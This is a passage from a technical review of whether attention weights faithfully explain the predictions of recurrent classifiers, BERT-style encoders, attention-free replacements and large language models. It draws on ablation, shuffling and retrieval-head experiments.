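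They ask whether the most heavily weighted position vectors contain the most information about the model's output. They sort the position vectors in each test text by attention weight, then pool the vectors of the same rank across texts. For each rank, they estimate the mutual information between vectors and outputs, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the output. They group the vectors into 50 to 200 clusters to make this estimate possible. They then compare the ranks' order by attention weight with their order by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's $\tau$ that emphasises the highest weights.

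With additive attention, the LSTM averaged 0.92 and the convolutional encoder 0.88. The average over all three encoders was 0.80, which implies about 0.60 for the context-free encoder if the three count equally.

This doesn't contradict Jain and Wallace, because the test applies to the LSTM's states rather than to the input words. A recurrent state can contain a summary of the whole text, and the attention layer can learn to give more weight to the states with the best summaries. A single word contains much less information about the output. The weights can therefore show accurately which states matter without reliably showing which words do. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that linking the input words to the output would take further analysis.

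An experiment by Wen and colleagues illustrates this limit. They trained LSTMs to match the original outputs with different attention, as Wiegreffe and Pinter had done, and $\tau$ fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. On AG News, $\tau$ fell by 0.05 even though the two sets of weights were almost as different as the distance measure allows (0.66 out of 0.69). Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is robust, but if two nearly opposite heatmaps both pass the test, a user cannot use it to determine which one shows the words that mattered.

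The method also pools texts, so a value near 1 means that top-ranked vectors are more informative than second-ranked ones across the whole test set. The value does not measure how often the order is right within a particular text.

Dot-product attention did much worse here than additive attention, averaging 0.45. This result and the figures from Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that the formula matters more than Jain and Wallace's "generally comparable" results implied. Wen and colleagues noticed that the models with low values had flatter weights. If two positions have weights of 0.051 and 0.049, their order means little. When the researchers replaced softmax with a variant that tends to produce more uneven weights, $\tau$ rose or stayed the same in 85 of 99 models. The effect was less consistent in question answering and inference than in classification.

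### Heavy words that oppose the prediction

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the word with the largest attention weight counts against the model's answer, rather than supporting it as readers of a heatmap usually assume. They removed that word and checked the model's confidence in its original answer. If the confidence rose, the word had been lowering it, and they counted a violation. They averaged over three ways of removing a word: deleting it, masking it and setting its attention weight to zero.

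The table shows the average violation rate for models with one attention layer. Most of these models process text, using an LSTM or a convolutional encoder with additive or dot-product attention. A few answer questions about images.

| Ranking method | Violations |
|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% |
| Attention | 30.9% |
| Input × gradient | 12.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5% |
| Attention × its gradient | 6.9% |

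In nearly a third of cases, the most heavily weighted input counted against the answer. Because attention weights have no sign, even a faithful heatmap can give such an input the darkest shading, and a user would be wrong to read that input as a reason for the answer.

The test can count a violation even when the deleted word supports the predicted label. In the invented review, "film" has a positive token score of 1, but the logit of the whole review is 1.1. Deleting "film" from the input of a context-free model raises the logit to 1.20, because the remaining words are slightly more positive on average. The test would count this as a violation. It also treats a rise in confidence of 0.001 the same as a rise of 0.5.

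Liu and colleagues attribute the violations largely to the missing sign, but their comparison also points to errors in how attention ranks words. On Yelp, attention had a violation rate of 31%. Giving each weight only the sign of its gradient lowered this to 16%, while multiplying each weight by only the size of the gradient, which leaves every value positive, lowered it to 15%. On AG News, the sign lowered the rate from 28% to 18%, and the size lowered it to 7%. Attention must therefore often have put its largest weight on a word with little effect, whose removal could move the confidence either way. These ranking errors would remain even if readers stopped treating dark words as support.

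Violations also became more common when Liu and colleagues added nonlinear layers to the LSTM and convolutional models on Yelp and SST. This happened with almost every method they tested, including those based on gradients.

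## Transformer encoders

In a recurrent classifier, the encoder combines information from the words before the attention layer weights the resulting vectors. In a transformer encoder such as BERT, information passes between words only through self-attention, so altering the attention weights changes the vectors the encoder produces.

### Attention as part of the encoder

Every position in a transformer encoder has its own query in every head, and so its own set of weights over the whole text. The layer adds what the heads collect to the vector the position already had:

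$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_{h} O_h \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}^h\, v_j^h$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^h$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ in head $h$, $v_j^h$ is the value vector of position $j$, and $O_h$ is a learned matrix. The base version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 128 tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks), its 144 heads produce about 2.4 million weights, while a recurrent classifier produces 128.

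BERT puts a classification symbol in front of the text, and the output layer usually receives only the final vector of that symbol. Any information about the words that the model uses has to reach this position through self-attention.

For a task with two texts, such as a premise and a hypothesis, BERT receives both as one sequence with a separator symbol between them. Each head can give weight to words in either text, so the same weights that relate words within a text also relate the premise to the hypothesis. If the weights are fixed across inputs, the hypothesis words still receive information from the premise, but always from the same positions, regardless of where the relevant word is. Both texts remain available, unlike in the recurrent models that lost the hypothesis under uniform attention. A drop in performance under fixed weights is therefore better evidence that the model needs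 weights computed for each input.

### Shuffling the weights layer by layer

Vashishth and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on single-sequence and pair-sequence tasks and trained a transformer for English–German translation. They then shuffled the trained models' attention weights, first in one layer and then in more and more layers at once. Performance fell substantially on all three types of task, including single-sequence tasks, where shuffling had hurt their recurrent models much less.

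They explain this with their gating argument. BERT computes the weights with respect to a given token instead of a fixed query, so attention does not reduce to a gate, and altering the weights matters even when there is only one text.

A simpler explanation is that the experiment damages the encoder. If a head copies information from the previous word, the vector at "good" in "not good" also contains the negation. After shuffling, "good" receives information from an arbitrary word instead. The next layer computes its queries, keys and values from the damaged vectors, and its own weights may be shuffled too. The nearest equivalent in a recurrent classifier is scrambling the LSTM's connections between words, which would presumably hurt sentiment classification as well.

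Vashishth and colleagues say that in the translation model, shuffling cross-attention or the first part of the decoder almost stops information from flowing from encoder to decoder. Shuffled cross-attention does still deliver source information to the decoder, but from the wrong words.

The experiment shows that these models use their attention weights. But it alters all the heads of a layer at once and measures only the overall score, so it doesn't show whether the weights in any one head rank the words by their effect on the output. A head that always gives 0.9 of its weight to the previous word could be essential to the model, even though its heatmap would look the same for a favourable review and a hostile one.

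### Making one head or one layer uniform

Much smaller changes to BERT can have almost no effect. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the base model on seven tasks from the GLUE language benchmark, then disabled one head at a time by making its attention weights uniform, without further training. On every task, disabling some heads improved performance. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B, which asks how similar two sentences are, to 1.2 points on MRPC, which asks whether one sentence paraphrases the other.

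Disabling all 12 heads of the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a small entailment dataset. It lowered accuracy by up to 0.2 points on MNLI (the GLUE name for MultiNLI) and on QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

These gains are probably overstated, because the best of 144 heads will show some improvement by chance and the validation sets of RTE and MRPC contain only a few hundred examples. The small losses are more informative. A head with uniform weights still passes on the average of the text, the other heads in the layer remain intact, and each position keeps its previous vector. BERT can therefore tolerate losing one head's learned weights even if it depends on the weights of the heads as a group.

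For STS-B and RTE, however, the same two heads were important. On a random set of inputs, both gave high weights to words that appear in both sentences. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that word-by-word comparison is a good strategy for these tasks. They found no similarly clear role for the important heads in the other tasks. This is some of the most direct evidence that self-attention compares two texts, although it rests on inspecting heatmaps by hand.

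*How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) disables whole types of attention head in the large version of BERT, again without retraining, and tests the model on SQuAD, where it must mark the answer to a question in a passage. Removing all the "diagonal" heads, which concentrate on a word and its neighbours and so depend mainly on position, makes the model useless. Removing all the "vertical" heads, in which every word attends to the same few tokens, lowers accuracy by less than 1.5%. Giving uniform weights to the "dense" heads, whose weight is spread widely, lowers it by less than 10%. The paper calls the values of these dense weights trivial, which is too strong if the loss is close to 10%.

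### Average weights in place of learned ones

In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) separated the fixed part of each head's attention pattern from the part that depends on the text. They ran a pretrained model on unlabelled texts, averaged each head's weights position by position, and used these averages as the head's weights for every input. To keep positions comparable, they always put the closing separator at the end of the input and, for pairs of texts, the other separator in the middle.

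The encoder stayed frozen, and only a small classifier on top of it was trained, once with the original attention weights and once with the averages. The classifier combines the vectors from all positions and layers. Across six models and six tasks, replacing every head's weights reduced performance by 8% on average. Replacing only the half of the heads that depended least on their own weights usually did not reduce performance.

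The table gives the scores for the base version of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. In the column "no exchange", each position gives all its weight to itself. The last column shows what share of the difference between "no exchange" and the original model the average weights preserve.

| Task | Input | Original | Average weights | No exchange | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | One sentence | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 64% |
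| CoLA (grammatical acceptability) | One sentence | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 63% |
| MRPC | Two sentences | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| MNLI | Two sentences | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 40% |
| Names in a text | Label for each word | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 92% |
| Parts of speech | Label for each word | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 100% |

The 8% figure understates the importance of attention. Even with no exchange between words, the model scored 0.63 on MNLI, because the classifier on top combines all the positions and can compare the two sentences to some extent by itself. Fixed weights recovered less than half of what the encoder's attention added to that score. The paper also gives 20% as the largest loss from replacing all the heads, but the score on CoLA fell from 0.47 to 0.31, a relative loss of 34%.

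The shares are rough because the published scores have only two decimals, and for MRPC the whole range is 0.05. Still, the average weights preserved a larger share on single sentences than on pairs. They preserved the most on tasks that label each word, where the label usually depends on nearby words. In the large version of RoBERTa, they preserved only 38% on SST-2 and 19% on MNLI, which agrees with Hassid and colleagues' finding that better models lose more when their weights are made constant.

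Attention weights averaged over the MNLI texts worked about as well on the other tasks as weights averaged over each task's own texts, so the fixed part of the pattern seems to depend little on the subject or the task. About 90% of the averaged heads favoured a word and its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on the special symbols, often along with neighbouring words. But when every head used the same generic pattern, with weights that fell off with distance, SST-2 accuracy was 0.79, no better than with no exchange between tokens.

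Performance fell more on predicting masked words, the task for which these models were pretrained, than on the six test tasks. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to specialisation in the pretraining task. They cite as evidence ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task and lost much less. But ELECTRA was already far worse at predicting masked words, so it had less to lose. Another possible explanation is that predicting masked words requires more attention to the particular text.

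### Training encoders without self-attention

*Synthesizer* (Tay, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) replaced self-attention before training, so that the rest of the network could adapt. It modified T5, a transformer that treats every task as turning one text into another. In the Random version, each head starts from a random table of scores and adjusts it during training, but the resulting weights are the same for every text. In the Dense version, each position computes its scores from its own vector alone, so the weights differ from text to text, but no score depends on a comparison between two words.

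Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021), in *FNet*, went further and replaced self-attention with a Fourier transform, which has nothing to learn:

$$X_k = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i nk/N}$$

Each new vector $X_k$ is a sum over all $N$ positions, with coefficients that depend only on the position numbers $n$ and $k$. The model applies a second transform across the components of each vector and keeps the real part of the result. The coefficients can be negative, so they aren't attention weights and can't be shown as a standard attention heatmap.

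The gMLP of Liu, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Pay Attention to MLPs*, learns a single table of mixing weights $W$ in each layer. It splits each position's vector into two halves, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and computes

$$s(Z) = Z_1 \odot (W Z_2 + b)$$

The weights in $W$ do not depend on the text, but the multiplication lets the content of one word change the effect of another. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts masked words better, was 5.14 with mixing alone and 4.35 with the multiplication. A comparable BERT model reached 4.26. The same paper describes aMLP, a gMLP with one small attention head in each layer.

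The next table compares each replacement with a model with ordinary self-attention from the same study. SST-2 has one sentence per example, while the other tasks have two texts. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions have no answer in the passage.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, FNet study | 93 | 91 | 84 | – |
| FNet | 95 | 80 | 72 | – |
| FNet with attention in the last two layers | 94 | 88 | 78 | – |
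| T5, Synthesizer study | 92.2 | 91.7 | 84.7 | – |
| Dense Synthesizer | 89.9 | 86.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Random Synthesizer | 91.2 | 87.6 | 77.6 | – |
| Random Synthesizer plus ordinary attention | 92.2 | 92.3 | 85.0 | – |
| BERT, gMLP study | 93.8 | – | 85.6 | 78.6 |
| gMLP | 94.2 | – | 83.7 | 70.1 |
| aMLP | 93.4 | – | 85.9 | 80.9 |

FNet reached 92% of BERT's average score, with large differences between tasks. It did slightly better than BERT on SST-2 but lost 11 points on QNLI and 12 on MNLI. The Random Synthesizer lost 1 point on SST-2 and 7 on MNLI. The gMLP did slightly better than BERT on SST-2 but lost 1.9 points on MNLI and 8.5 on SQuAD 2.0. In each study, restoring some ordinary attention recovered much or all of the losses on tasks with paired inputs but changed little on SST-2.

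Tay and colleagues attribute the division to the joined input, which lets self-attention in the encoder also serve as cross-attention between premise and hypothesis. A sentiment task doesn't need this. Results from their Dense model support the explanation more specifically than they point out. Its weights depend on the text, yet it did no better on pairs than the Random model. The benefit seems to come from comparing one word with another, rather than from having different weights for different texts.

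Liu, Dai and colleagues reached the same explanation independently. Their heatmaps for selected MNLI examples suggest that the small attention heads in aMLP mainly align the two sentences. They didn't erase individual weights, so it is unclear how accurately the heatmaps rank the aligned words.

Model size also affects the gap between the gMLP and the transformer. In a series of models trained the same way, the gMLP trailed the transformer on MNLI by 3.8 points at about 60 million parameters and by 1.7 at about 360 million. On SQuAD 2.0, a gMLP with 941 million parameters scored 82.1, while a BERT model about a third the size scored 81.0. A large enough network can therefore compare two texts without self-attention, though less efficiently.

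In the FNet study's control with no mixing between words, the model scored 48% on SST-2 and 34% on MNLI, which is about chance. If its output layer reads only the classification symbol, as in BERT, that layer received no information from the text, so these scores would not prove Lee-Thorp and colleagues' claim that mixing is essential. RoBERTa without any exchange between words still scored 0.80 on SST-2, because its classifier combined every position. In another FNet control, with fixed random mixing, the network scored 76% on SST-2 and 51% on MNLI, so the choice of fixed pattern matters too.

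### Does the pattern of the recurrent models return?

The encoders also lose accuracy, but far less than the recurrent models. On MultiNLI, the basic recurrent model fell to roughly chance when retrained with uniform weights, while FNet reached 72% and the gMLP 83.7%. These models differ in many ways, including pretraining, but an output layer that never received the hypothesis could hardly have reached such scores. The contrast supports the view that most of the recurrent models' loss came from cutting off the second text. The encoders' smaller loss is therefore a better estimate of how much these tasks need weights that depend on the input.

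CoLA does not fit the division between one-text and two-text tasks. It has one sentence per example, yet the Random Synthesizer scored 41.2 and the Dense version only 18.9, against 53.1 for T5. Judging whether a sentence is grammatical can require relating words whose positions vary, such as a verb and a distant subject. The FNet results are less clear, since the large FNet scored 78 on CoLA, compared with 71 for the large BERT. Still, the number of texts is probably only a rough guide to whether a task requires matching words at unpredictable positions.

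Results on long single texts are also mixed. In a smaller experiment, a version of the Random Synthesizer with fewer parameters scored lower than a transformer on AG News (86.5% vs. 88.8%) but higher on film reviews (83.4% vs. 81.3%).

Removing some attention weights changes a model much less than setting all of them to fixed values. *Data-Informed Global Sparseness in Attention Mechanisms for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that BERT stays competitive on SST-2, MNLI and QNLI with more than half of its attention weights removed. The sentence-pair tasks, MNLI and QNLI, are not noticeably more affected than SST-2, presumably because the remaining weights depend on the input and the model can still use them to compare the two texts.

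Recent work still reports the gap on sentence pairs. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) describes the gMLP as weak at reasoning across sentences. *WNet* (2026), which replaces attention with a wavelet transform, includes a control model that keeps the multiplication but mixes no tokens. The multiplication may help even without mixing, so only a gain over this control is evidence that mixing helps. The study used a small training budget, and none of its models, including BERT, did much better on CoLA, MRPC, RTE and STS-B than always giving the most common answer. All of these tasks except CoLA use sentence pairs, which suggests that training on such a small budget can reveal little about them.

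*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (2025) distinguishes random attention that still depends on the text from attention with a fixed random pattern. Random attention depends on the text if, for instance, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values while the word vectors vary. Success with this type does not show that a model can do without input-dependent weights. Using a fixed random pattern, the study finds that many tasks do not need the full power of input-dependent attention.

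### Why shuffling and retraining give opposite impressions

Shuffling suggests that BERT needs its attention weights even for sentiment classification, while FNet suggests that the task hardly needs them. The results differ partly because, as with the recurrent models, a network can adapt during retraining but not after it. In an encoder, shuffling also destroys the fixed part of each head's pattern, while most replacements provide some fixed pattern of their own.

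For text $x$, the weights $A(x)$ of one head split into the average $C$ over many texts and the deviation $D(x)$ for this text:

$$A(x) = C + D(x)$$

Replacing the weights with their averages, as Hassid and colleagues did, removes $D(x)$ and leaves $C$. Making the weights uniform or shuffling them removes both, but shuffling assigns large weights to arbitrary words.

A hypothetical head that always gives 0.9 of its weight to the previous word has the same weights on every input. Replacing them with their average therefore changes nothing, but shuffling them destroys this pattern. A second hypothetical head gives 0.9 to the premise word that matches the current hypothesis word and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among nine other words. If the match is equally likely to be at any of the ten positions, the average weight at each position is 0.1. Replacing this head's weights with their average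 lowers the matching word's weight from 0.9 to 0.1, the same as every other word's.

A model that relied only on the first head would lose no performance if its attention weights were replaced with their averages, but would lose a lot if they were shuffled. A model that relied only on the second head would lose a lot in both tests. Sentiment tasks in BERT seem closer to the first case, and the matching heads that Kovaleva and colleagues found for STS-B and RTE are examples of the second.

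The amount by which a head departs from its own average is easy to measure. For the weights of position $i$ it is

$$d_i(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j |A_{ij}(x) - C_{ij}|$$

This is the total variation distance applied to the weights instead of the outputs. It is 0 for the previous-word head and 0.8 for the matching head. A value near 0 means the head's heatmap would look much the same for any other text, so it cannot explain why this text received its label. A high value shows that the heatmap is specific to the text, but the difference in weights may not affect the label.

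Some designs fall between the two extremes. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) trains a model with ordinary attention, selects some heads from their attention statistics, gives them fixed patterns and then resumes training. Because the model can adapt to the fixed heads, a good final score would show that training can compensate for them, but not that the model made no use of their input-dependent weights before the heads were fixed.

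### Reading BERT's weights on a classification task

FNet and the gMLP show that a network can classify sentiment on SST-2 without self-attention, but their success provides very little evidence about the heatmaps of a trained BERT. The evidence from average attention weights is more relevant because it concerns a model trained with attention. RoBERTa kept most of its accuracy on SST-2 when its attention weights no longer depended on the sentence. Hassid and colleagues suggest that explanations based on the attention matrices may therefore not be crucial to a model's success.

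This is a reasonable warning, but it applies to pretrained models with a separate classifier. They acknowledge that attention may work differently after fine-tuning, and people normally fine-tune BERT. Accuracy of 0.87 instead of 0.91 also means at least 4 more errors per hundred sentences, and the particular weights may have decided the answer for those sentences.

A reader who wants a single heatmap from BERT will probably look at the last-layer attention weights of the classification symbol, because the output layer takes that symbol's vector as input. Kovaleva and colleagues found that these weights fall mainly on the separator for most of their tasks, including sentiment analysis, but mostly on punctuation for STS-B, RTE and QNLI. By the last layer, the vectors at those positions can contain information from the whole text, so even a faithful weight on a full stop would not show which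 words contributed to the full stop's vector.

A head whose weights make linguistic sense is also an unreliable choice for explaining a model's predictions. In the pretrained model, 2 of the 144 heads tended to link words that belong to the same event, such as "agitated" and the person who is agitated. Disabling either head in the fine-tuned models did not lower accuracy on any of the tasks. A heatmap of either head's weights would look convincing to a reader, even though the model could classify the texts just as well without that head.

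A training setting can lead one classifier to produce a sharp heatmap and another with similar accuracy to produce a diffuse one, so a concentrated heatmap does not show that attention matters more. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) raises the learning rate of the query and key parameters and leaves the other settings unchanged. The weights become sharper, while predictive performance stays comparable.

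A reasonable first test of a particular BERT classifier is to replace the attention weights of all its heads with their averages and record how the logits change for each text. If the logits barely change, the attention heatmaps for that text explain little about its label. If they change a lot, restoring the learned weights one head at a time can show which heads are responsible, though heads that work together may need to be restored together. The tester can then mask the words those heads highlight in the input, with random words as a control. For sentence pairs, the tester should restore the weights between the two texts separately from those within each text, because these encoders depend most on learned attention when comparing the texts.

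## Language models that generate text, and hybrids with few attention layers

A modern language model uses one network for sentiment analysis, question answering and translation, and the prompt determines the task. The model predicts each token from the vector at the last position, so an ordinary transformer without any attention would predict from the last token alone, whatever the task. Informative tests therefore remove only some attention layers or heads, or use a hybrid, whose recurrent layers also carry information between positions.

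*Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025) illustrates this bottleneck with models that turn a document into one vector for search. When attention layers were removed, models that use the last token's vector could no longer tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Models that average the vectors of all positions performed better, presumably because the average still includes every word, as uniform attention does in a review classifier.

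### Dropping attention layers

Large models can lose many attention layers with little effect on their average scores. He, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *What Matters in Transformers?* that Llama-3-70B performed comparably without half of its attention layers. *Attention Is All You Need but You Don't Need All of It* reports that removing a third of the attention layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model lowered its average benchmark score by 0.9%.

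Averages can hide large differences between tasks. *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) gives separate scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (finding the likely continuation of a text), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

| Attention layers skipped | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
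| 10% | 52.8 | 78.9 | 40.0 |
| 25% | 52.5 | 78.3 | 42.3 |
| 33% | 51.2 | 77.0 | 42.2 |

The study left out MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, for lack of time. The omission is unfortunate because, in later experiments, performance on MMLU depended on attention far more than performance on ARC or HellaSwag did.

*Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) skips attention only in the top layers. Some models were surprisingly robust to this on questions about capitals, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and news summaries, but every model fell to chance on arithmetic. On SQuAD, the lower layers may already have moved the answer from the passage to the last position. The paper suggests that arithmetic needs attention in the top layers too because every token of the problem is critical.

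Skipping a layer removes its value vectors along with its weights. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) uses an intervention that isolates the weights. It sets the query and key matrices of one layer to zero, so every score is zero and each earlier token should receive the same weight. The importance of layer $\ell$ is then

$$\delta\text{Recall}(\ell) = S(M) - S(M^{(-\ell)})$$

where $S$ is average accuracy on three tests of looking something up in the prompt, $M$ is the intact model and $M^{(-\ell)}$ is the altered one. This is the language-model version of imposing uniform attention on a finished classifier. Because all three tests require lookup, the measure can find the layers that matter for it but cannot show whether other tasks need them less.

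### How to find and mask a retrieval head

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the individual heads that copy information from a long prompt. They inserted a sentence, the "needle", into a long unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answers. Each time the model wrote a token, they checked which input token had the largest weight in each head. A head gets credit if that input token lies in the needle and is the same as the token just written. With $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copied in this sense and $k$ for the tokens of the needle, its retrieval score is

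$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies 9 of the needle's 10 tokens scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model, varying the needle, its position and the length of the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. In every model family they examined, only 3% to 6% of heads were retrieval heads. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same criterion.

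High scores alone wouldn't show that the model uses these heads, so they masked the highest-scoring ones and, as a control, the same number of random heads. Masking 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50, while random masking had a much smaller effect. When they masked only some of the retrieval heads, a model might recall that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich but leave out which park to eat it in. With more heads masked, one model still wrote a fluent sentence but recommended the beach instead.

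They also tested other tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct. For questions about recent news articles, which the model could not answer from memory, masking retrieval heads reduced F1 by 9.2% and 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference. On MMLU, the grade-school maths problems of GSM8K and the multi-step questions of MuSiQue, masking retrieval heads had little effect when the model gave only an answer. It reduced performance considerably when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because each step refers back to the question or to earlier steps. How much attention a question requires can therefore depend on how the prompt asks for the answer.

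These experiments support using attention as a guide to copying. Wu and colleagues chose the heads by their attention weights alone, and masking confirmed that the model used them. When the model made up an answer instead of copying one, the largest weight in these heads was mostly on the first token of the input, much as translation transformers put spare weight on the end of the sentence. However, the retrieval score covers only words that the model repeats exactly, so it doesn't test the weights behind a paraphrase or a judgement.

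### The same questions in two formats

An MMLU answer is the letter of the correct option, so the model has to connect its answer with a label in the prompt. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traces this step to two kinds of attention head. In Llama-3.1-8B, a gather head collects the content of each option at the line break that follows it. In the next layer, an aggregate head puts most of the last position's attention weight on the line break after the correct option.

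They tested one such pair in a version of the model that keeps only the layers up to this point and, in the last two of those layers, only these two heads. This version scored 66.3% on MMLU. Its score fell to 24.4% without the gather head and 25.6% without the aggregate head, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on knowledge tasks, which compare the probabilities of complete answers instead of asking for a letter, stayed at 39%.

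The drop is this steep partly because the pruning removed any other heads that might have done the same work. The full model had to retrieve one number from a list of 20 word–number pairs. Removing the gather head lowered its accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

The weights in this pair of heads are also informative about positions but misleading about words. The aggregate head's heatmap correctly shows which option the model chose, but its darkest cell is a line break. A reader would also need the gather head's heatmap to find the words that produced the vector at that line break. This is similar to the recurrent model that could answer "garden" with its weight on a full stop, but here the two steps are in separate heads, so a tester can examine each one.

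Bick and colleagues then compared two formats of the ARC-Challenge questions. In the regular format, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the possible answers. In the chat format, the model writes its answer in a conversation. The table shows accuracy before and after they disabled 20 heads that matter for retrieval.

| Model | Regular, intact | Regular, 20 disabled | Chat, intact | Chat, 20 disabled |
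|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.5 | 42.0 | 76.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.9 | 47.3 | 84.3 | 49.3 |

The larger model lost 7.6 points in the regular format and 35 in the chat format, although the questions require the same knowledge. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to relevant content being spread over the turns of the conversation. Having to write an answer may also contribute. Classifying tasks by subject or by number of texts would miss this difference.

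Bick and colleagues' MMLU results seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues. Disabling 20 heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score from 68.1% to 38.1%, whereas masking retrieval heads barely affected Mistral's answers without written reasoning. The models differ, but so do the methods of choosing heads. Wu and colleagues score a head only on steps where the token it weights most heavily is the one the model writes, so an aggregate head that puts its weight on a line break when the model writes "B" scores nothing for that step. Bick and colleagues instead disabled each head in turn and measured the loss on the word–number task, which can identify such a head whichever token it weights most heavily. Masking the heads chosen by each method in the same model would show whether the difference in methods explains the conflict.

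### A memory of fixed size

State-space layers are a modern form of recurrent layer. They carry information forward in a state $S_t$, which they update with each token's vector $x_t$ and from which they compute an output $y_t$:

$$S_t = A_t S_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t S_t$$

The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ how it adds the new token, and $C_t$ what it reads out. The state has the same number of components after 100 tokens as after 100,000, so the same components have to hold information about different tokens. An attention layer instead stores a key and a value for every token. According to Wu and colleagues, this storage takes more than 50 gigabytes in a Llama 2 model for 100,000 tokens, compared with less than 1 gigabyte for 2,000.

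Substituting the earlier states into the formula gives the contribution of each token:

$$y_t = \sum_{j \le t} C_t\, A_t A_{t-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j\, x_j$$

The factor in front of $x_j$ is similar to an attention weight, but it need not be positive, and the factors don't sum to 1. If each step keeps 99% of the state, a token 1,000 places back retains 0.004% of its original contribution. Layers such as Mamba adjust their matrices to the text and can keep chosen information longer. But when a question follows a long passage, such a layer has to select what to keep before processing the question, while an attention layer can use the question to search the stored passage.

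Bick and colleagues found gather and aggregate heads in state-space models too, with smoother patterns that spill over to neighbouring tokens. The pruned Llama needed one aggregate head to come close to the full model's MMLU score. Llamba-8B, a state-space model trained to imitate Llama, needed two, and Falcon-Mamba-7B needed four to reach 86% of its full score.

The table shows how disabling such heads affects different tasks. Zamba2-7B is a hybrid with about six state-space layers for each attention layer, and only its attention heads were candidates for removal. SWDE requires extracting facts from a web page, and BBH requires multi-step reasoning. The last column gives the average for the knowledge tasks.

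| Model | Heads disabled | MMLU | GSM8K | SWDE | BBH | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 90.8 | 45.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 79.5 | 29.2 | 64.8 |
| Llamba-8B (state-space) | 0 | 60.7 | – | 20.0 | 11.0 | 69.1 |
| Llamba-8B | 20 | 59.0 | – | 18.6 | 11.4 | 68.6 |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | 0 | 65.1 | 60.5 | 91.7 | 33.0 | 70.6 |
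| Zamba2-7B | 20 | 57.3 | 27.6 | 75.1 | 28.9 | 67.5 |
| Zamba2-7B | 60 | 36.2 | 7.2 | 39.6 | 15.9 | 66.5 |

Disabling 60 of the hybrid's heads lowered its knowledge scores by at most 4.1 points, but removed more than half of its SWDE score and nearly all of its ability to solve maths problems. Although the comparison does not include disabling random heads, the stable knowledge scores make it unlikely that the interventions simply damaged the whole network.

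Llamba's scores barely changed, and Bick and colleagues infer that it divides retrieval among many weak heads. Its MMLU results fit that explanation, but its SWDE score started at 20.0, so it had little retrieval ability to lose. Bick and colleagues also write that Llamba kept over 95% of its performance across retrieval and knowledge tasks after losing 30 heads, but its SWDE score fell by 9.5%.

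A list of retrieval heads made with one task may leave out the heads that matter most for another. Disabling ten heads chosen on the word–number task lowered MMLU by 2.1 points. In a separate experiment, Bick and colleagues picked nine attention heads in Zamba2-7B that were important for MMLU itself. They set to zero only the last row of each head's attention matrix, which holds the weights for predicting the next token. MMLU fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while knowledge scores stayed at 70%.

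The reverse experiment started with a version of Llamba whose layers had each learned separately to copy the corresponding Llama layer. This version scored 33% on MMLU. Replacing layer 17 with the original attention layer raised the score to 50%, while restoring only one head of that layer raised it to 44%. Most other replacements had little effect or lowered the score.

### Hybrids with no attention at all

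A hybrid model's recurrent layers still connect the prompt to the output when every attention head is switched off. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, switched off all the attention heads in RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has attention in only four of its 32 layers. All three models then scored 0% on a needle-in-a-haystack test, even when the prompt repeated the text and the question.

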